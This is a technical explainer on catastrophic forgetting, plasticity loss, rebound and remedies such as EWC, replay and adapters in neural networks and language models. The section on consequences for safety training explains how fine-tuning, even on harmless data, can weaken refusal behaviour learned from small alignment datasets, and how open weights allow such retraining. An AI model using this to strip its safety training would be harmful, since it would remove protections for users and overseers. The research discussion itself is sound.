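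The two 2026 studies also differ on whether developers can undo the damage. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing one direction from each weight change. Han and colleagues removed the shared drift from the output embeddings but recovered less than 5% of the loss, because other changes in the same rows had come to compensate for it. These results don't contradict each other, since the first concerns recall of particular facts and the second prediction of ordinary text, but the first doesn't guarantee that forgetting is generally reversible.

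### How much do released models forget?

These experiments were designed to produce forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in almost 30 pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after further training. They found far less than the continual learning literature had led them to expect.

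Harmon and colleagues compared answers question by question, because averages can hide forgetting. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right both before and after training, but 10% of its answers changed from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The usual measure of backward transfer, the average change in accuracy, would be zero. Harmon and colleagues count the first 10% as forgetting and the second as a gain.

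Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later failed. If a is the accuracy before training, b the accuracy after it and k the number of options, the researchers estimate the share of such cases as

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

In the example this is 0.2/3 × 0.2, or 1.3%, which leaves 8.7% as forgetting. The formula assumes that lucky guesses are no more likely than other answers to be wrong the second time. If the model is instead guessing again, it will be wrong three times in four, and chance alone could account for up to 5%. The published figures may therefore overstate forgetting. A second measure, based on agreement between repeated runs, showed the same trends.

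The results for six of the models, after the correction for guessing, show how widely forgetting varied:

| Model | Further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| QwQ (32B) | Reasoning | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct (7B) | Following instructions | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Following instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
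| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Programming | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Forgetting can be severe in released models too. OpenMath2, for example, lost more than half of its predecessor's knowledge. INTELLECT-2 forgot and gained very little, and the researchers suspect that its training barely changed it. Larger models usually forgot less than smaller ones in the same family. Many models did worst in the "culture" category, where Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 25.3%, but that category has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations.

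Some of the measured forgetting is also a loss of access to knowledge the model still has. Models trained on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program, where the scoring software missed it, so Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find such answers. Specialised models also seemed to forget a great deal when given a bare question, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

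The results differ from those of earlier studies partly because the training was different. Continual learning experiments often train a model on one narrow task after another with no old data, and the biography experiments use new facts unrelated to the old ones. Companies usually train on a broad mixture, which can include material similar to what the model already knows, and they have good reason not to release a model that has lost its general abilities. Among the reasoning models, those trained only on mathematics or code generally forgot more than those trained on mixed data. The researchers saw no systematic difference between reinforcement learning and training on example answers, but the models they compared also differed in size, data and starting point.

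*CapTrack* (2026) compared legal training data with a general collection of instructions and found no consistent advantage for the general data, which complicates the finding about mixed data. Whether training data comes from one domain seems to matter less than its more specific properties.

Broad pre-training probably helps too. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a remedy Hetherington presented in the 1990s, which was to train a network first on many items similar to those it would learn later. French reports that this eliminated catastrophic forgetting in highly regular domains, because the new items closely resembled what the network already knew. McCloskey and Cohen's network had no such pre-training.

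The labels also make the gap between the two sets of results look larger than it is. Harmon and colleagues class forgetting of 10–20% as moderate, but they list an earlier study by Luo and colleagues as showing high forgetting because of a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The two figures measure different things, since Luo and colleagues' figure is a net loss, whereas Llama 3.1 Instruct forgot 10.8% and gained slightly more. A net loss is worse for overall accuracy, but gains elsewhere don't help a user who relied on the answers Llama lost.

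## Loss of plasticity, and elasticity

Forgetting happens when new training damages old abilities. Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Fine-tuned language models can also resist change through rebound, in which they learn a new behaviour but a little further training brings back the old one. Some papers call this elasticity, although that word is also used for the goal of adapting quickly without losing old abilities.

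The accuracy table used to score continual learning helps distinguish these problems. A network that scores 90% on every task just after learning it, but only 60% on the early tasks at the end, has forgotten without losing plasticity. If its score just after learning falls from 90% on the first task to 75% on the thousandth, and the tasks are equally hard, it has lost plasticity, however well it retains earlier tasks. Detecting rebound requires training the model again after fine-tuning and checking whether it returns towards its original behaviour more readily than it moves elsewhere.

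### Thousands of equally hard tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet. In each task, the network had to tell apart a different pair of the 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses. There are about half a million possible pairs, so the sequence could run for thousands of tasks without repeating one, and later tasks were no harder than early ones. The researchers tested the network only on new images from the pair it had just trained on, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score.

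Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and predicts from a weighted sum of the pixels. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the networks still learned something, but their depth no longer helped. The learning rate and network design affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell severely across a wide range of both.

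Another experiment resembles the choice companies face when new data arrive, whether to keep training the old network or start afresh. The researchers trained a network on five categories of images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, then added five at a time until there were 100, keeping the old data in the training set. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier training gave the old network an advantage at first, but it fell behind after 40 categories and ended 5% less accurate. This may be one reason continued training on old and new data together often disappoints.

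In reinforcement learning, a network can lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same. A simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. As its way of walking changed, the robot encountered different situations, so its training data kept changing even though the floor and its body did not.

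### Suspected causes

A network's layers consist of units. A common type, the ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit has one input x between 0 and 1, a weight of 2 and a constant of 0.5. If a large training step moves the constant to −3, the sum 2x − 3 lies between −3 and −1, so the output is 0 for every input. Small changes to the weight or the constant do not affect the output, so their gradients are zero. Gradient descent cannot reactivate the unit unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the number of units active less than 1% of the time rose rapidly, and most of the robot's units also became inactive.

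Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can slow learning in networks that use normalisation. When a normalisation step rescales a unit's output to a fixed size, the result depends only on the direction of the unit's weights, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect on it. But larger weights are harder to turn. A step of length 0.01 at right angles to the weights turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 0.57 degrees and one of length 10 by about 0.057 degrees. The optimiser Adam takes steps of much the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so when the weights are ten times larger, the network learns as if its learning rate were ten times lower.

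The third suspected cause is a fall in rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that a layer's units produce. If two of three units always give the same output, the next layer has only two distinct signals to combine. Units with identical incoming and outgoing weights also receive identical gradients, so gradient descent never separates them. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues connect such problems to the curvature of the loss. They found that before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss no longer curves noticeably in most of the directions where it once did, so gradient descent makes little progress.

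### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow replacement of little-used units. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary gradient descent step.
2. It updates a utility score for every unit. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, so it estimates how much the unit contributes to the next layer.
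3. Among units older than a set minimum age, it selects a tiny fraction with the lowest utility.
4. It gives these units new random incoming weights, sets their outgoing weights to zero and resets their age.

A unit with an average output of 0.01 and outgoing weights that total 0.5 has a utility of 0.005, while one with an output of 0.8 and weights that total 1.5 has a utility of 1.2. Replacing the weaker unit barely changes what the network computes. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it adds nothing until training adjusts them. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the minimum age the program would replace it again at once. The program rarely replaces units. At a rate of one in 100,000 per step, it replaces one unit in a layer of 500 about every 200 steps.

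Continual backpropagation performed best on the ImageNet pairs and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for lasting learning, which needs a random component. The ImageNet results don't fully support this, because L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights with no random component, also kept improving the network over at least 5,000 tasks. The robot experiment is better evidence, because L2 regularisation alone kept the weights so small that the robot could not settle into a good way of walking, and adding continual backpropagation improved the result. Some popular techniques worsened the loss of plasticity, including Adam, normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training.

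Later methods change what the program resets, or avoid resets. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) describes a method that resets a unit when evidence suggests its activity has collapsed, and reports better results than competing methods across a range of problems. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) examines resets of individual weights, which can leave a unit's useful connections in place. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) instead focuses on choosing the function that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, so that units are less likely to go silent.

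Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, goes further and says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's overview of its interview with him. The 2024 experiments do not test this, because the ImageNet experiment never returned to old pairs and the CIFAR-100 experiment kept all the old data.

The algorithm could even increase forgetting. Suppose a unit responds only to whiskers, and the network was trained on cats but is now being trained on stop signs and school buses. The unit is inactive on the new images, so its utility falls until the algorithm replaces it. Ordinary training would have left its incoming weights largely unchanged, because an inactive unit receives no gradient. Preventing forgetting would require a measure of utility that also includes old tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation,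 which slows changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial sequences of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models on natural text. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the embedding table, on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. They repeated this cycle with fresh text, for up to 48 cycles in total. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded it. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner.

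At first, practice on other languages helped most models to learn Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% on this measure for the largest. Eventually every model got worse. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a power law to the point of onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%, so the delay grows more slowly than the model. The formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. If the formula held for released models, the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion weights and some 15 trillion tokens of training, would be past its onset. The 70-billion version would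 be far short of its onset, which would come at about 60 trillion tokens.

That extends the line far beyond the models it was fitted to, which had at most 314 million weights, and two of them fit it poorly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues do cite some support from larger models. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that models with a billion weights did worse in fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, but they saw no consistent decline in models with 7 billion weights at 2 trillion tokens. The effect in the Vietnamese tests was also small enough for differences between the languages to obscure it. Each model's baseline was its own result after one cycle, so a decline doesn't mean that the model had become worse than a new network, whereas on CIFAR-100 it did.

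Three of the smaller models also declined when the researchers trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause, if they were a cause at all. The model with 27 million weights did worse than its baseline after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Ordinary pre-training may therefore also reduce plasticity if it lasts long enough relative to the model's size.

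Neither weight growth nor inactive units matched the timing of the decline across models. In the model with 106 million weights, average weight size fell for twelve cycles after the decline began. The 12-million model lost the most plasticity, but its number of inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle, whereas over 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became inactive. Attention heads combine information from different positions in the text. Some came to focus on very few positions and others spread almost evenly over all of them, but neither change consistently preceded the decline.

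Keeping weights small may still help. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, and developers usually set its strength to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pre-trained models at different strengths and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table shows the best of the strengths they tried, with performance after fine-tuning measured by the average over six reasoning tasks.

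| Model | Pre-training tokens per weight | Best for pre-training loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that predicted text best was not the one that learned new tasks best. A developer who chooses settings by pre-training loss can therefore end up with a less adaptable model. The experiment does not show how plasticity changes over a long sequence of updates, since each model went through one round of fine-tuning.

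### Rebound and the compression argument

Elasticity as a goal means fitting a new domain quickly while keeping or recovering earlier abilities. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, calling a model elastic if training on a small dataset can return it to roughly its behaviour before fine-tuning. The paper divides this into resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the quick return to that behaviour after fine-tuning. A model could rebound strongly and still fail at the goal, because it loses what it has just learned.

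Their theory relies on a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, since a token with predicted probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability one eighth takes three. Lowering the loss therefore improves the compression. Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a program that compresses all its training data together, with limited capacity.

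Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ a much smaller dataset for alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and D₃ an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the changes in compression, after an adjustment that makes datasets comparable, satisfy

change on D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × change on D₁

Suppose the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data and the constant is 1. If the later fine-tuning raises the loss on the pre-training data by 0.0001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the alignment data by 1 bit per token. An increase of 1 bit halves the typical probability of the right token, while an increase of 0.0001 bits lowers it by less than 0.01%.

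Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so a spring 10,000 times stiffer than the other stretches one ten-thousandth as far. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the model's shift away from a dataset's distribution corresponds to the stretch. The comparison is limited because a stretched spring returns by itself when released, whereas a model's weights change only with further training.

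The theorem simplifies heavily. It represents text as strings of zeros and ones in a branching tree, and assumes that a model reproduces the tree's probabilities perfectly down to a depth that grows with the model's size. It also assumes that responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main weakness of their theory.

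The theorem also ignores the order of training, which is a more serious simplification. It weights each dataset by its size, as if the model had trained on everything at once. Suppose an answer makes up 10% of a million pre-training examples and 90% of a thousand fine-tuning examples. Weighting by size gives that answer a probability of 10.1%, but a real model that trained on the thousand examples last might produce it close to 90% of the time. The theorem leaves out this advantage of recent data, which causes catastrophic forgetting. It gives a reason to expect small datasets to lose influence under further training, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much.

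### What the experiments measured

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a version after each stage. They trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers, and compared the losses. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This fits the theory, but the later version had already trained on the data that shaped the earlier one, while the earlier version had not trained on the later data. That familiarity could explain at least part of the difference without any tendency to revert towards pre-training.

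The rebound experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started out more positive, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Their higher starting point would explain why they fell further, but not why they ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as rebound followed by resistance once the model is close to its original behaviour. They found a similar pattern when they used safe and unsafe answers instead of positive and negative reviews.

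Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama versions pre-trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as pre-training increased. Ji and colleagues conclude that rebound grows with model size and pre-training data. But larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour. A pre-trained model can also write both positive and negative reviews, so a model that becomes negative has not quite returned to its original state. Training the models towards a third behaviour, equally far from the current one but not in the direction of pre-training, would help to distinguish rebound from fast learning.

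The TinyLlama result also shows why rebound should be distinguished from loss of plasticity. TinyLlama has about 1.1 billion weights, so according to the formula from the Vietnamese tests, its plasticity should start to decline near 2 trillion tokens, where this experiment begins. But additional pre-training made it respond faster to the negative reviews. The findings are compatible because learning an unfamiliar language is a different task from switching to a tone the model has already learned.

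### How early training can be both kept and forgotten

Pre-training may resist change even though fine-tuning can make a model forget much of what it learned there. This is possible partly because behaviour can change completely while the weights still hold most of what produced the old behaviour. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, for example, recall of the invented people's hometowns collapsed and then partly recovered.

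Later training stages can also leave such traces. In the chat model that Zheng and colleagues studied, ten examples were enough to bring refusals back, so its original safety training may have survived. The behaviour that comes back therefore depends on which one the next training data reinforces, as well as on how much data originally trained each one.

Some early knowledge does disappear, as the slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments shows. Knowledge from larger datasets is damaged less, which may help explain the loss if the same is true of parts of a dataset. Billions of pre-training examples follow English grammar, but perhaps only a handful contain a minor politician's birthday. The birthday would then be about as vulnerable as a small fine-tuning dataset. A model can keep its general habits through many rounds of fine-tuning and still lose thousands of individual facts.

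### Consequences for safety training

After pre-training, developers teach most models to refuse dangerous requests, using far less data. If the inverse relation holds even roughly, later fine-tuning will weaken this behaviour much more than it weakens general abilities, and tests of general ability will not reveal the damage. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened models' safety behaviour. A company that updates its model every month would therefore have to repeat its safety tests each time. If the weights are openly released, anyone can train the model further, and the original developer has no opportunity to test the result.

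An obvious response is to put examples of the desired behaviour into pre-training. In the formula, increasing those examples from one ten-thousandth to one hundredth of the size of the other pre-training data lowers the ratio that multiplies the damage from 10,000 to 100. Ji and colleagues say that a related measure, cleaning the pre-training data, makes a model's final behaviour easier to shape. But they do not consider it cost-effective, and they look instead to future alignment algorithms that change more than surface behaviour. Their experiments tested neither approach.

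Adjusting pre-training settings may take fewer resources. Safety was one of the twelve tasks in Han and colleagues' weight decay experiments, and there too, models pre-trained with more weight decay than usual learned better from fine-tuning. The experiments didn't test whether the safety training would last. If a small dataset can easily move a model's weights towards safe behaviour, another might move them away just as easily.

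## Protecting old weights, replaying old data and adding new parts

Most classical remedies for catastrophic forgetting fall into three families. Protection methods restrict changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on, replay methods put old examples back into the training data, and separation methods add new weights for new tasks.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known protection method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It treats the weights θ as unknown quantities and each dataset as evidence about them. If a network learns task A from data D_A and then task B from independent data D_B, Bayes' rule gives

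log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B. The second is the posterior from task A, the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data, which now serves as the prior for B. It contains all the information about θ from the old data, so a learner that had the exact posterior would no longer need those data.

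Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a deep network. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on θ_A, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic function, so finding the most probable weights amounts to minimising

loss on B + (λ/2) × sum over weights of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

Here λ sets the importance of the old task, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. Fᵢ is the squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, averaged over A's inputs and over answers drawn from the trained model's predictions. Near a minimum, it equals the curvature of A's loss. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ, so weights that barely affect A can move freely.

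In the earlier two-weight example, task A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and task B has input (0.6, 0.8) and target 0. Ordinary training on A and then B ended at (0.64, −0.48), where the output on A is 0.64 instead of 1. For squared error, the Fisher information of a weight is the average of its squared input, apart from a constant factor, so after task A it is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The penalty therefore holds w₁ near 1 and leaves w₂ free. For any positive λ, training ends at (1, −0.75), which solves both tasks and is the only point where the sum of B's loss and the penalty is zero. If the penalty instead used 1 for both weights and λ were 2, training would stop at (0.82, −0.24), where the output is 0.82 on A instead of 1 and 0.3 on B instead of 0.

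Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. When all weights were made equally hard to change, the network forgot less but could not learn the new task properly. With EWC, it forgot less and still learned the new task. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, where playing every game at human level or better would give the maximum total score of 10. With ordinary training, the agent's total never reached 1, while with EWC it learned to play several games.

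### Where the penalty fails

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, one number per weight. The full matrix also records how weights act together. Suppose the two tasks swap inputs, so that A has (0.6, 0.8) and B has (1, 0). Training on A from zero gives the weights (0.6, 0.8). Task B requires w₁ = 0, and w₂ would then have to rise to 1.25 to keep A's output at 1.

The diagonal entries are now 0.36 and 0.64, so the penalty pulls both weights towards their old values. B's loss does not depend on w₂, so w₂ stays at 0.8. Depending on λ, w₁ settles between 0, which solves B but gives an output of 0.64 on A instead of 1, and 0.6, which preserves A but leaves B unlearned. No value of λ solves both tasks. With the full matrix, the penalty would be (λ/2) × (0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ − 1)², which is A's own loss up to a constant factor, and training would reach (0, 1.25), which solves both.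 But the full matrix for a network with a million weights has about half a trillion distinct entries.

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) used a network small enough to compute the full matrix. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the diagonal scored about 0.09 and equal stiffness about 0.01. EWC can still work well when the network knows which task it faces. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports a final accuracy of 84.9% with EWC and 69.5% without it on pairs of CIFAR-10 image categories. Computing the diagonal on all the old images lengthened training by 55%. Using only 500 images lengthened it by about 7% and gave almost the same accuracy, 84.6%.

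EWC fails almost completely when the network has to work out the task itself. In de Haan and colleagues' class-incremental test on Split MNIST, EWC reached 19.8% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for no protection, 71.1% for a replay method with 200 stored examples and 98.2% for training on all the digits together. Training on 2s and 3s lowers the network's scores for 0 and 1, because these are never the right answer in the new data. The weight changes responsible differ from image to image, but EWC's pull towards the old weights depends only on the current weights, so it cannot cancel those changes, even with a better Fisher matrix.

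EWC also does poorly on facts. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and then on new ones. EWC slowed the forgetting, but the models ended up knowing no more of the old facts than models trained without it. The paper's analysis, which covers a one-layer model, attributes this to the number of weights that matter. A penalty can preserve what a token such as "John" contributes only if all the relevant weights are important enough for the penalty to hold them close to their old values.

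Two other methods protect old tasks without penalising changes to individual weights. Learning without forgetting, by Li and Hoiem, records the old model's outputs on the new task's inputs and penalises changes in them. It needs no old data, but it protects old behaviour only on inputs like the new ones. Gradient projection stores the directions in which weight changes would affect old tasks and removes them from each new gradient. In the two-weight example, this works whichever input comes first. However, each new task can add directions to the store, and once they cover every possible direction, as they do after two tasks in that example, the network can no longer learn.

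### How much old data does replay need?

Replay keeps the old task's loss in the training objective, so its gradient opposes updates that would harm the old task. The simplest version stores a sample of old examples. If privacy or ownership prevents this, a separate generator network can produce imitations, or a language model that is being trained can write them itself.

Each replayed example uses computation that could have gone to a new one. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) therefore compares methods using the same amount of computation. With 5% replay, a run of 100 billion tokens contains 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

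Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured the effect on current models. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on German text and tested it on general text and on multiple-choice questions:

| Share of replay | Loss on German | Increase in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.793 | 0.419 |
| 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 |
| 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 |

Without replay, the typical probability the model assigned to the right token in general text fell by about a third. With 17% replay, it fell by about 3%, and the model learned German almost as well as without replay. Replay protected multiple-choice scores less completely. They fell by 10.8 points without replay and by 3.9 points with 32% replay, possibly because the researchers replayed data from another model family, Nemotron, as Qwen's own training data are not public.

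More replay is not always better. In medical training, *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising the share of replayed data from 0% to 50% reduced forgetting but steadily weakened learning of the new domain. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 25% replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but 50% replay was not.

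Thede and colleagues use the model's losses to set the share of old data in each batch. At each step they score twice as many examples as they will use, then train the model on the highest-scoring half. An old example's score is the rise in its loss since training began. A new example's score is the gap between its current loss and its loss under a model already specialised in the new domain. At first no old example's loss has risen, so the share of old data starts near zero, and it reaches 19–32% by the end. On legal text, a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model forgot 43% less than with a fixed 10% share, while learning the new material equally well. The method requires training the specialised model first, and the researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences may be chance.

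The variety of the replayed data matters as well as the quantity. Wang and colleagues compared replaying one biography for every person with replaying two biographies for half of them. The amount of replay was about the same, but the models forgot noticeably less when it covered everyone.

### Replay that the model writes itself

*Forgetting in Language Models*, the May 2026 study that found spare capacity to be necessary, also tests whether text a model generates itself can replace stored data. A model with 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000 in turn. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, and the researchers mixed these into the new task's training data.

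Replay can use two different losses. The ordinary one trains the model to predict each token of the old text. The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the old model's:

KL = sum over tokens of p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

If the old model gave two possible tokens 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. It is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. On text that the old model wrote, both losses push the weights in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the old model's probabilities for all tokens instead of one sampled token.

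The choice between a KL penalty and ordinary training matters more when the replayed text doesn't come from the model itself. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that begins a document, the model wrote articles, stories and code resembling pre-training data. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting in tests of science and general knowledge, and so did a KL penalty on the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model had a second new distribution to learn.

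Replaying old data cannot add capacity to a model. In one comparison, models with 6 million weights were fine-tuned on Spanish after pre-training. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, regardless of how the penalty was set. Companies often train small models for a long time to keep running costs low, which may make those models harder to update.

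The study also found that lowering the learning rate eventually stops reducing forgetting. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate and still forget little, so they reached the same Spanish loss in less time.

A model's owner can list only some of the abilities worth keeping, so it matters whether replay also protects the others. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to judge the stance of a text and tested it on four tasks excluded from the replay data. Average accuracy on these tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points with replay of a single other task. When the model generated replay data for four other, varied tasks, accuracy on the excluded tasks rose by 1.1 points, and the gain on the new task was the same. In a separate experiment with medical questions, they used 59 of a fixed total of 256 examples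 for replay. The largest loss on an excluded task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain in medicine also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5 points.

### FOREVER's replay schedule

Spaced repetition helps people remember by scheduling reviews after one day, two days, four days and so on. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to language models. It measures time by the total distance the weights have moved rather than by training steps, because a step can change the model a lot or hardly at all. One "day" is the distance the weights move in the first 24 steps of a task, and the method replays old data on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30.

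If the first 24 steps cover a distance of 6, the first replay comes at a distance of 6 and the second at 12. If the steps after that first replay are half as long, the second replay comes 48 steps later instead of 24. During replay, the program trains on stored examples and penalises movement away from the weights at the end of the previous task. The penalty grows when recent steps are longer than the early ones and shrinks when they are shorter.

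Feng and colleagues stored 2% of each task's data and tested Qwen3-0.6B on a sequence of 15 language tasks, mostly classification. FOREVER's average final score was 69.4%, compared with 68.1% for the next-best method and 64.5% for replay at fixed intervals. Training on all the tasks together gave 77.8%. FOREVER's scheduling closed about a third of the gap between fixed-interval replay and joint training.

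### Adding weights for new tasks

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues proposed in 2016, prevent forgetting by freezing the network after each task and adding a new one for the next. Each new network also receives the internal features of all the earlier networks as inputs, so new tasks can build on old features. But ten tasks need ten networks and 45 sets of connections between them, and later learning cannot improve performance on earlier tasks.

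Low-rank adapters (LoRA) cost far less. Instead of changing a weight matrix W, LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + BA

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A developer can keep one adapter per task and switch between them, so learning a new task doesn't affect the old ones. That protection is lost if a single adapter is trained on every task in sequence. Earlier work found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but in a mathematics experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, it learned less and forgot more.

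Sparse memory layers divide the weights much more finely. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a study from Meta, replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model searches the memory four times and uses the 32 best-matching slots from each search. Fine-tuning every slot that the new data touch still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The program therefore gives each slot a score:

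score = share of lookups in this batch × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of background batches of general text (1,000 here), and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot with 1% of the lookups scores 0 if every background batch uses it, and 0.046 if only nine do. The program trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

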